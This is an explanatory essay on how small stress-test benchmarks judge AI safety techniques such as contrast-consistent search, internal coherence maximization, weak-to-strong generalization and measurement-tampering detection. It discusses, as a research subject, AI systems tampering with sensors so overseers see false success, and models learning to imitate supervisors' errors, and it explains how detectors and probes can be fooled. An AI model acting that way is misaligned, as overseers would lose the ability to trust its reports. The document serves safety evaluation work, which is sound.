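# Judging AI safety techniques by small stress-test benchmarks: when a high score is progress and when it exploits a gap from reality

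## What is a stress-test benchmark, and what does it stand in for?

A stress-test benchmark is a set of test cases for testing a technique meant to make AI systems safer. Its builders include a difficulty they expect the technique to face in real use. They know the correct answers and withhold them from the technique until scoring. Researchers use these benchmarks because there is often no way to score the technique in real use.

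The difficulty comes from how developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to predict text. People then steer it by writing example answers or by marking which of two answers is better, which works as long as they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that good human supervision becomes difficult or impossible to get for models with superhuman capabilities. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that a model trained on unreliable supervision can learn to imitate human mistakes, or to write false claims that people would rate highly.

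One use that Canavan and colleagues have in mind is a model that monitors other AI systems for lawbreaking no human would notice. A technique is supposed to make the monitoring model report its findings truthfully. This is an example of a target situation, the real use a technique is meant for, where the correct answers are usually unavailable.

Suppose someone applies the technique to ten thousand such cases. Scoring its verdicts requires ground truth, meaning the correct verdict for each case, but the only verdicts available for comparison come from human reviewers, whose blind spots were the reason for wanting the technique. Scoring against the reviewers measures agreement with them, so a technique would lose a point for finding a violation they had all missed and would score highly if it reproduced their errors. The truth sometimes emerges later, but only in cases that somebody eventually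 noticed, and those are a poor sample of the ones nobody did. Canavan and colleagues warn that a bad technique may therefore fail silently until it fails catastrophically.

So researchers test techniques on problems with known answers. A popular choice is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. In the version that Canavan and colleagues use, each problem comes with two solutions written by language models, one right and one wrong. The researchers give a technique the solutions without labels, let it score how likely each one is to be correct, and compare those scores with the labels they held back. While the technique trains, it also may not use any information about what share of the training examples is correct, or whether every example has a correct answer.

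The pretence is not quite complete. Some of the techniques produce a scale without indicating which end means "true", and for these Canavan and colleagues pick whichever orientation scores better. That choice uses one bit of ground truth, which is a minor concession, but anybody using the technique on the real problem would have to get that bit from somewhere else.

Somebody knows the answers to a benchmark, and no builder can remove that difference from the target situation. It tends to bring other differences, since questions with known answers are often tidier or more familiar than the ones people cannot settle. A benchmark-reality gap is any difference that can change how well a technique works. A technique exploits the gap when it scores well because of a property that the benchmark has and the target situation lacks, or may lack. For example, a technique that works only if examples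 split about evenly between two labels could do very well on a test set with one right and one wrong solution per problem, but badly on a company's code, nearly all of which is harmless.

### Ranking models, testing techniques

Most of the benchmarks that make the news are instead used to rank models. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that expert humans can do in several hours. The standard example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The test stays fixed while the models change, and once the leading models all score near the top, their scores no longer differ enough to rank them.

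To test safety techniques, researchers keep the model fixed and vary the technique. Canavan and colleagues run all their tests on two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta that was far from the frontier by 2026. A weaker model is acceptable here because they want to know how much each technique adds to what the model can already do. If a technique scores nearly perfectly, somebody may decide to deploy it, whereas near-perfect scores on a benchmark for ranking models mean that its makers need a harder one.

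People talk about a gap between benchmarks and reality in both AI capabilities and AI safety. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast transcript, covers the gap for ordinary capability benchmarks, where people can often check how a model performs in real work. Benchmarks are usually designed to be easy to grade, but the situation that a safety stress test stands in for is not easy to grade.

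"Stress test" can also mean a staged experiment on a model's behaviour. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, uses the phrase this way. Researchers give a model a goal and some tools, add a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight, and watch whether it stays within its constraints. Those experiments test the model, whereas the stress tests discussed here test a safety technique, and the model used may be well behaved.

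An ordinary benchmark becomes a stress test when its builder adds the expected difficulty on purpose. Canavan and colleagues do this to GSM8K, an ordinary benchmark, by adding to each prompt a character who agrees with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Language models tend to go along with stated opinions, so a technique that looks for whatever the model represents most strongly may find the character's opinion before it finds the truth. A property of this kind is called a salient feature. The researchers also run the same techniques on the plain version, so they can measure how much the added difficulty lowers the score.

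The plain version leaves out several difficulties. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, a January 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues say that all their results hold under "idealized conditions". Their training sets were roughly balanced between true and false, no common feature was more salient than the truth, and every example had an objective answer.

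### The techniques

Three terms come up throughout this research.

Unsupervised elicitation means getting a model to output what it has learned without using human-provided labels. The hope is that the model already contains the answer and training only has to bring it out. Wen and colleagues' algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true/false labels that don't contradict one another and in which the model can predict each label from the others. It then trains the model on those labels.

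Easy-to-hard generalization does use labels, but only for easy examples that people can check, in the hope that the behaviour carries over to hard ones. The easy examples in Canavan and colleagues are labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The hard sets include the maths solutions and sequences of computer commands, some of which are malicious.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. Canavan and colleagues run each claim through the model twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and the probe turns the difference between the two sets of activations into a truth score. Researchers can train a probe with no labels, with labels for easy problems, or with the correct labels for the task itself, so both unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods can use probes.

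### Keeping score

An accuracy of 78% is hard to interpret by itself, because it could be an excellent result on a hard task or one that wasn't worth the effort on an easy task. Researchers measure two other numbers to tell which it is.

The baseline is performance without the technique. For methods that work through prompts, Canavan and colleagues use two baselines, a prompt with no examples (a "zero-shot" prompt) and a prompt whose examples have random labels. For probes, the baseline is a probe with random weights. The ceiling is performance with correct labels, which the target situation would not provide. These labels are used either in the prompt's examples or to train a probe.

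Performance gap recovered (PGR) places the technique between the two:

PGR = (technique − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

With a baseline of 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a technique at 78%, the PGR is (78 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.9. A PGR of 0 means the technique did no better than the baseline, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as training on the correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues report their results as the share of the gap that each method recovers.

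A PGR of 0.9 means the technique closed 90% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. In this example, it cut the error rate from 40% to 22%, which removes less than half of the mistakes, and even the ceiling has a 20% error rate. Whether the remaining errors matter depends on what people use the answers for, which PGR doesn't measure.

A PGR is hard to interpret without its baseline and ceiling, which also depend on choices the researchers make. If more training data raises the ceiling in the example to 90% while the technique stays at 78%, its PGR drops to 0.6. Something like this happened to Shrivastava and colleagues when they enlarged their training sets. A stronger baseline also lowers the PGR. If the baseline is 70% instead of 60%, with the ceiling back at 80%, the PGR is 0.8. When the baseline and ceiling are close together, small changes in either can change the PGR a lot.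 For one dataset, on guessing the gender of a blog's author, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a baseline of about 75% and a ceiling of about 78%, while Wen and colleagues had about 65% and 80%. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that a difference in prompt format explains part of the discrepancy. A technique at 77% would have a PGR of 0.67 on the first pair of figures and 0.8 on the second.

Accuracy can mislead when one kind of case is rare. If 99 of every 100 command sequences are safe, a program that always answers "safe" is right 99% of the time but catches no malicious sequences. For such tasks researchers prefer AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, two malicious sequences and three safe ones make six malicious-safe pairs.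 If a monitor rates the malicious sequence as more suspicious in five of them, its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The program that always answers "safe" also gets 0.5, because all its scores are tied.

AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so it does not set a threshold between "flag" and "ignore". A technique can also rank maths solutions well while scoring political opinions that have no correct answer just as confidently. Canavan and colleagues therefore measure confidence separately when they test for that failure.

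### The exchange of January 2026

Shrivastava and colleagues ended their post by calling for harder datasets that capture difficulties such as false human beliefs that a model represents strongly. A commenter approved of the aim but worried that developers would then deploy the "minimum viable fix". In the commenter's hypothetical example, training on 3,000 examples fails to solve some problem, so the developer moves to 30,000 examples, a tenth of them about not exploiting human vulnerabilities. This solves the problem 90% of the time on the latest benchmarks that capture it. The commenter admitted to being "pretty biased" against deploying such a fix.

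The numbers are invented, but the sequence is plausible. A benchmark exposes a failure, and the developer adjusts the training until the benchmark no longer shows it, then treats the good score as the reason to go ahead. Because the developer used the benchmark to choose the fix, the score is weaker evidence than it would be for a technique developed without it.

The reply did not share the commenter's distaste. Its writer would be "pretty excited" about using a technique, and would welcome a minimum viable fix that worked robustly, on conditions that come to five when set out separately:

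1. The technique solves most of the problem, with 90% as the working figure.
2. It does so across several stress-test benchmarks that are reasonably analogous to the target situation.
3. Those benchmarks include new ones built by other people.
4. The technique does not seem to exploit a benchmark-reality gap.
5. People use it in situations where solving 90% of the problem helps.

The reply also gave an example of a technique with a benchmark-reality gap, which is to train only on easy examples where the truth is salient and the developer knows it. According to the reply, this technique also does not work very well in practice once the hard data differ enough from the easy data.

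The two positions are closer than they look. The commenter's imaginary developer meets the first condition and perhaps the second, but has offered nothing on the other three. The two sides disagree mostly about how much to trust those remaining conditions, and there the commenter has a point, because the wording is subjective. The benchmarks should have "felt reasonably analogous", and the technique should be one that "doesn't feel like" it exploits a gap. A developer who wants to ship will feel this more readily than an outsider will. Only the solved share can be read directly from benchmark scores, and even that depends on the choice of baseline and ceiling. The last condition concerns the use more than the technique, so the same fix could be valuable for one use and worthless for another.

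The condition about other people's benchmarks already matters for this line of work. Fabien Roger of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, is an author of the ICM paper, the January post and the February stress tests. The two later pieces came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Despite this overlap, the later researchers tried to reproduce the earlier results and could not. But researchers who work together are likely to share ideas about what might go wrong in the target situation, and a technique can fail in ways that none of them thought to test for.

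## How is a benchmark made to resemble a problem whose answers nobody can check?

Benchmark builders start by guessing which feature of the target situation might defeat a technique, such as a supervisor who makes systematic mistakes, and build a dataset with that feature. Then they hide the correct labels, decide what information the technique may use, and set a baseline and a ceiling. At each step they are claiming that the benchmark resembles the target situation in some respect, and they can be wrong.

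By naming the feature, a benchmark's designers claim that this difficulty will arise in real use and will matter more than the ones they leave out. Their choice can determine which technique looks best. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, studied benchmarks for a related problem, in which a neural network relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer only in its training data (such as grass in photographs of cows). The best methods on one benchmark performed poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem. That advice is hard to follow when nobody can check the answers to the problem to see what makes it difficult.

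Researchers who build such a benchmark claim that nothing in the data gives the answer away. That was not true of the original datasets for "quirky" language models, which are deliberately trained to reason correctly in some contexts and use a faulty rule in others, to test whether a detector notices the switch. (A later section considers whether such models resemble ones that misbehave on their own.) Every normal example contained the name "Alice" and every quirky one the name "Bob". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could pick up on this difference. A detector could therefore score well without noticing any faulty reasoning, but it would have no such names to rely on when a model misbehaves in real use. The remedy was to use more names and keep some back for the final test.

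The last three steps are easier to get wrong without noticing. Builders can hide the labels from the technique, but the people developing it may still check its score after every change and keep whatever raises it. The rules about what a technique may see can allow too much, or forbid something that would be available in practice. The ceiling is supposed to represent everything the model could do with good supervision, but may fall short.

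Two designs from 2023 involve all of these choices.

### Measurement tampering

Developers often train AI systems on outcomes that they can only measure indirectly. For instance, they check whether a program passes its tests because they can't check its behaviour on every input. A capable system might learn to manipulate several such measurements at once, so that it appears to have achieved the outcome when it hasn't. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced four datasets for testing ways to detect this. Roger later co-wrote the 2026 stress tests.

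Each example consists of a text describing some actions, several yes-or-no measurements, and a hidden label for whether the desired outcome actually occurred. In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always match the truth. This represents an early stage of training, when an AI system still imitates people and its overseers understand its actions well enough to rule out tampering. In the untrusted part, the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the outcome did not occur. The researchers call such a case a fake positive and score a technique by how well it distinguishes fake positives from real ones, measured by AUROC. A technique may train on everything except the hidden labels of the untrusted examples.

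| Dataset | Outcome to judge | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is a diamond object still in a software "vault" after a protector and a robber have run their code? | The vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness, and whether its printed description contains "Diamond" | Code built from simple actions that never fool the measurements |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | Simply written stories from a narrower set of prompts |
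| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list, which would trigger three edits? | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Texts without other edits that imitate those three |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | The result of each test case | Functions of four lines or fewer |

In one fake positive from the diamond dataset, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as the diamond and rewrites the vault so that it reports a diamond's shine and prints the word "Diamond". The robber's code then removes the diamond and leaves the rock.

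The researchers put the tampering into these datasets themselves, through code templates and prompts; no AI system was trying to deceive anyone. In the function dataset, a fake positive is a wrong program that happens to pass the tests, and nothing interferes with the tests themselves. One reviewer of the project complained that the boundary between measurement tampering and other ways of gaming a target was hard to pin down, and this dataset supports that complaint.

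The builders tried to block shortcuts. A detector might separate many of the stories by flagging anything that sounds criminal, so in the untrusted stories the AI often makes its profit by hacking, identity theft or forgery, which sound like tampering but do bring in the money.

Roger and colleagues also had to forbid prompting, even though it would have worked. The correct labels for the stories came from asking GPT-4 whether the company's account would really contain the money, so anybody with a good chatbot could solve that dataset by asking. The researchers expected this to fail in the target situation, where a model may know things that no human does. The training text contains no examples of people answering such questions correctly, so a model might answer with what humans would believe. They therefore fine-tuned (trained further) smaller models, from 350 million parameters for the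 diamonds to 7 billion for the text properties. For the function dataset, they made the test less realistic by showing the model the test cases, because it could hardly predict the test results otherwise. They called this "very unrealistic".

All the techniques start from a model trained to predict the measurements. The researchers hope that a model can't predict what the sensors will show without first inferring what happened. The most successful technique, probing for evidence of tampering, uses botched attempts. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered. The researchers train a probe to tell such inconsistent examples from trusted ones, and hope that it also flags tampering that fooled every measurement. A "dirtiness" probe is trained to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the guess that fake positives look stranger than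 real ones. Another method removes information about whether all measurements were positive from the activations, then trains a probe on what remains, using the trusted examples. Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model to predict the combined measurement, leaving out untrusted examples where every measurement was positive. The simple baselines train on the trusted examples alone, or on all the measurements as if they were true.

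On the diamond dataset, the probe for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the correct labels. Roger and colleagues say in their discussion that the best techniques almost matched it, but in their results section they say that none came close. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering was again the best but remained far below a nearly perfect ceiling, and exclusion fine-tuning failed. On the text properties, the same probe beat the simple baselines but did not come close to the ceiling. On function correctness, no technique beat the simplest baselines.

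The techniques did best on the dataset that their developers call the least realistic and worst on the one closest to a problem that programmers will soon face. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the poor scores reflected bad techniques or bad datasets. They point out that a failed attempt at tampering leaves no strong evidence in the text and function datasets, and think this makes those datasets "considerably less realistic". They may be right, but their best technique depends on that kind of evidence, so the argument comes close to judging a dataset by whether the technique works on it. Whatever the explanation, they expect their techniques to fail seriously in some core cases of tampering.

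The researchers had a theory about which connections inside the model exclusion fine-tuning would weaken. But when they ran only part of the procedure, they got an AUROC of 0.90, slightly higher than with the full technique, and concluded that the theory probably didn't explain the good score. Scores also barely changed when they replaced Python's keywords and other common words with arbitrary letters. This hints that the models relied mostly on patterns in the generated data and little on knowledge of code. A technique that depends on such patterns might not work on code that real systems write.

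### A tractable case?

Roger and colleagues chose tampering because they saw it as a tractable case of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report something it knows but its overseers don't. The Alignment Research Center, another AI safety organisation, set out the problem in a 2021 report, which is also the source of the diamond in the vault.

Detecting tampering may be easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, because tampering has some structure to look for. If two cameras watch the diamond and an AI system hacks only one, the footage conflicts, whereas a clumsy but honest attempt to guard the diamond would usually end with both cameras showing an empty vault. Successful tampering also has a distinguishing feature, which is that it makes the measurements agree for an unusual reason. Both cameras normally show a diamond because there is one, and a model that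 predicts their footage may compute the agreement differently when both videos are forged. Both arguments need several measurements, and the researchers call their view that this structure makes detection easier "quite speculative".

They were bolder about how much a solution would achieve. They thought detecting tampering would solve the non-worst-case version of the problem in nearly every setting where people can measure the outcome robustly. Their example is an AI system running a power plant. The obvious ways for it to cheat are to buy electricity and resell it, or to hack the meters. Sensors would reveal both if nobody tampered with them.

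The reviewer objected that people can't construct robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they will want AI systems to do. Roger and colleagues had already conceded part of this. Their approach covers only concrete, short-term outcomes, and they doubted it would catch an AI system quietly doing bad alignment research, because people may not recognise good research in that field until the problem is solved. The reviewer was disputing the first step in building the benchmark, the claim that the target situation offers such measurements, rather than the scores. If the reviewer is right, a perfect score would still be encouraging for power plants, but we would learn little from it about judging a research plan, which has no set of sensors to compare.

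The reviewer still thought the benchmarks were a useful testbed and was disappointed that so few people had taken them up. The paper had two citations at that point. The reviewer thought that a conference submission and less convoluted datasets would probably have helped. There was some later use by the reviewer, who had worked with the benchmark and planned to publish results, and by another researcher, who released a trained measurement predictor for the diamond dataset so that others could replicate the work or try new methods. But this is little use for a benchmark meant to compare techniques from different research groups, and all the published scores above come from the people who designed both the data and the techniques.

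### Weak-to-strong generalization

In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to use a small model in place of the human supervisor. They reasoned that people would be weak supervisors of a superhuman model, so using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one should raise some of the same difficulties. The Redwood researchers later described their own problem as a special case of this one, in which the measurements act as weak labels that are correct on easy examples and unreliable on hard ones.

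The experiment runs as follows:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Its labels contain mistakes.
2. Train a large model on those flawed labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to serve as the ceiling.

This paper introduced PGR. The baseline here is the small model's own performance, so a large model that copied the small model's labels perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0. The hope is that the large model already understands the task and needs the labels only to identify which task is wanted. Experiments are quick because the design involves no human labour, and AI systems were later used to automate research on it.

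The results varied widely by task. On 22 standard language datasets, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, the largest students trained on weak labels often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but it fell as the student grew. In reward modelling, the third task, a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Developers use such models to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to real safety work. It also had the worst results, with a PGR of about 0.1 that almost never exceeded 0.2.

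Burns and colleagues then tried to improve on this plain training. On the language datasets, they added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For chess, they used a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. This helped in chess, but hardly at all on the language datasets and not at all on reward modelling. No method worked in every setting, and the researchers did not recommend deploying any of them.

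The researchers disclosed that they had compared results with the correct answers "many times" while developing the methods, though they held back GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language datasets throughout. One of their experiments suggests how much seeing the answers can help. When the student is much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rises early in training and then falls as it learns the supervisor's errors. Using the correct labels to choose the best stopping point added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language datasets, compared with training to the end. The researchers call this cheating and don't count it as a method.

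Burns and colleagues also name two ways their setup differs from the situation it represents. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, because they learn from so much human writing, and so may find it easy to reproduce a human supervisor's mistakes. Today's models have had no such practice at imitating small models. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, but that trend could well reverse when humans supervise future models, with more capable models better at imitating us.

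The other difference is that the large model's training data already included human-level answers. Simple science questions like those in one of the datasets almost certainly appeared in GPT-4's training text in some form, so the weak labels may only have had to bring out what it had already learned from human writing. Nobody will have written down superhuman knowledge. As a partial check, the researchers had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a model that had learned from images without labels, and the student still did significantly better than its supervisor. That makes it unlikely that leaked answers explain the whole effect, but it is a single experiment on images.

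Both differences would make the scores too high, so the bad results are stronger evidence than the good ones. A PGR of 0.8 on the language datasets might shrink once a model can easily imitate its supervisor and has never seen the answers, while the reward modelling result was poor even with those advantages. The team's first version of the paper listed as a finding that the usual training on human ratings "will likely" scale poorly to superhuman models. The conference version, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) under the same title, changed this to "may".

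*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical analysis, derives limits on the student's error and traces them mainly to the weak supervisor and the training objective. For the student to do well, the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate on new cases, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. Small models trained on correct labels for the task may meet these conditions better than people judging work they don't understand. If so, using small models in place of people is another way the benchmark is easier than the real problem.

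EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, repeated the experiment with public models, using Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. It tested them on the original 22 language datasets and a few additions. On four datasets, every model scored nearly perfectly, which left no gap to recover. On the remaining 21, the student always beat its supervisor.

The improvements replicated less well. The confidence term beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was small enough that it could be chance (p = 0.135 on one statistical test and 0.079 on another). EleutherAI also tried having the student relabel its own training data, and using probes to replace or filter the weak labels, but none of this helped consistently. These results don't contradict the jump to 0.8, since the original results also show little benefit from the confidence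 term at this scale. The replication supports the basic effect but didn't test that jump, because EleutherAI had no pair of models as far apart as the smallest supervisor and GPT-4.

The replication couldn't test the two stated differences either, because the group used mostly the same datasets, and its models had also learned from human text and had no special practice at imitating smaller models. Repeating a benchmark with new models and code guards against mistakes in the original work and flukes of one model family, but it can't show whether a small model's errors are like a person's. Burns and colleagues suggested checking this more directly by having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest current models and seeing whether the results look similar.

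Because its results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI argues that developers need to check whether a model has generalized the way they want. The group says this requires a "validation set" with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Nobody yet has one for the tasks that motivated this research.

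## What did stress tests show about methods that had scored well?

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to look for the truth inside a model when nobody has reliable labels. Later tests showed that CCS could pick up something other than the truth, and newer methods that scored well on ordinary benchmarks had the same weakness.

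### Contrast-consistent search

Like the probes in the later stress tests, CCS compares a "Yes" and a "No" version of each question. From the activations of each "Yes" version it subtracts the average over all the "Yes" versions, and it does the same for "No". This removes most of the effect of the final word, so the main difference left within a pair should be that one version is true and the other false. CCS then trains a probe to give each version a probability, p, of being true. The probe has no labels to learn from. Its training minimizes the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions:

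consistency penalty = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence penalty = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so there is a second penalty. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", its loss is 0 + 0.01. At 0.5 and 0.5 the loss is 0 + 0.25, and at 0.9 and 0.8 it is 0.49 + 0.64. The researchers argued that truth has this structure and that few other features in a language model are likely to have it.

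Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets covering tasks such as classifying film reviews and common-sense reasoning. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment that made the two answers equally common, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. CCS therefore had a PGR of about 0.24.

Another result looked more promising for safety. The researchers began some prompts with wrongly answered questions to see whether a model would keep answering wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model was still 83.8% accurate, so the probe could apparently find the right answer even when the model's output was wrong.

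However, the datasets made the method's task easier. The researchers had balanced the labels, and the prompts contained no other prominent feature that the probe might have picked up instead of the truth. They could also often find the truth with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most. They took this as a sign that truth tends to be salient in language models. It could also mean that CCS was finding whatever was salient, which happened to be the truth on these datasets.

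### Finding Alice's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, showed that this could happen, starting with a short proof. The proof works for any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. The probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't, and gives the "No" version the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both penalties are zero. A probe that only detects whether the word count is even can therefore have as low a loss as one that detects truth.

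The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them, or even that a simple linear probe can represent them. To test what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added a word to the end of each film-review prompt, "Banana" for a random half and "Shed" for the rest. CCS and two standard clustering methods classified the reviews well on the ordinary prompts. With the extra words, their accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

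No real dataset is likely to look like that, so the next experiment added a character's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion that the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment badly. This doesn't show that they were tracking her beliefs because, as the researchers point out, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer.

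A third experiment avoided that problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the text to be classified. In the prompt's worked examples, she labelled every topic correctly except companies, which she always mislabelled because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics well. The probes differed only in their random starting values. The clustering methods mostly got the companies right, so this failure was less general than the first two.

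Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would explain, although PCA doesn't use logical consistency. They predicted that more sophisticated methods would have similar trouble. A language model has to represent what many kinds of people believe in order to predict what they write, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) attempted one repair in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They grouped similar pairs of activations and normalized each group separately to reduce the effect of distracting features. Canavan and colleagues later tried this on maths problems in which a character endorses one solution and found no appreciable improvement.

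### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the 2025 algorithm, gets its labels from the model's predictions instead of a probe. Wen and colleagues, who include Collin Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, score a set of labels D with the formula

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D), the mutual predictability, is a sum of log probabilities. ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the log probability the model gives to the hidden label. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two solutions to the same problem that have different final answers but are both labeled true. The constant α, initially 50, sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can end up giving every example the same label, which makes the labels very predictable. This almost always happened on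 Alpaca, a dataset for comparing chatbot replies.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. Fix any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if that gives a higher score.
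4. Keep the change if U(D) rises. If U(D) falls, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on and is lower for larger falls.

The search can also return to examples it has already labeled and correct early mistakes. In one test, the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, and performance fell only moderately.

ICM scored 77% on GSM8K, compared with 67% for CCS, 91% to 63% on TruthfulQA (a set of questions about common misconceptions), and 68% to 53% on Alpaca. It matched training on correct labels on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and beat training on crowdworkers' labels on Alpaca. It also reached 80% accuracy at guessing the gender of a blog's author, compared with about 60% for human annotators.

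Wen and colleagues thought the results looked "too good to be true". They repeated the experiments on other datasets and on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. They also tested ICM on a task it should fail, where they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. A model has no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

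The poem test shows that ICM can elicit a concept only if the concept is salient, but not what happens when the truth is salient and something else is more salient. Wen and colleagues cite the DeepMind critique and think mutual predictability addresses it, but it isn't obvious why it would. If a model can easily tell which answer Alice prefers, labels that follow her preferences are also predictable from one another and needn't contradict each other.

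The researchers also tried ICM on a production-scale problem at Anthropic, and the results changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, they used ICM to label about 6,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. The final reward model scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with the other, as judged by another Anthropic reward model. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post on Anthropic's blog by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, also reports this result. Both assistants were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer and won 92% of comparisons with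 the human-supervised assistant.

The second version switched to Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, and reported an assistant that matched its human-supervised counterpart on average. It also compared reward models trained on 5,000 examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better without human labels, while Claude 4 Sonnet did better with them. Much of the difference came from two hard test sets, one of them on mathematics, where most of the reward models were close to guessing and the one built from Claude 4 Sonnet with human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to outperform human supervision once models are broadly superhuman. But in this comparison the stronger model was the one that benefited from human labels, and people could judge most of these tasks.

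### How much could simpler methods do?

Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to know which parts of ICM produced its good scores, so they took it apart and tried simpler methods on the same datasets.

The simplest approach, putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt, recovered 53–93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labeled examples, depending on the dataset. A model fine-tuned on labels produced this way recovered 62–96% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuning.

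Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the examples can show the model only what the questions look like and which words to answer with. On every dataset, prompts with random labels still produced at least half of the apparent benefit of correct labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels. The labels mattered more on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels and rose to about 68% with correct ones.

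The best of the simple methods added two steps. The first, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the next. The second makes the answers consistent between rounds by accepting the solution the model is most confident in and rejecting those that contradict it. Together they recovered 83–100% of the gap with prompting and 91–99% with fine-tuning, on training sets of about 2,000 examples. This method leaves out ICM's search for mutually predictable labels, although bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly.

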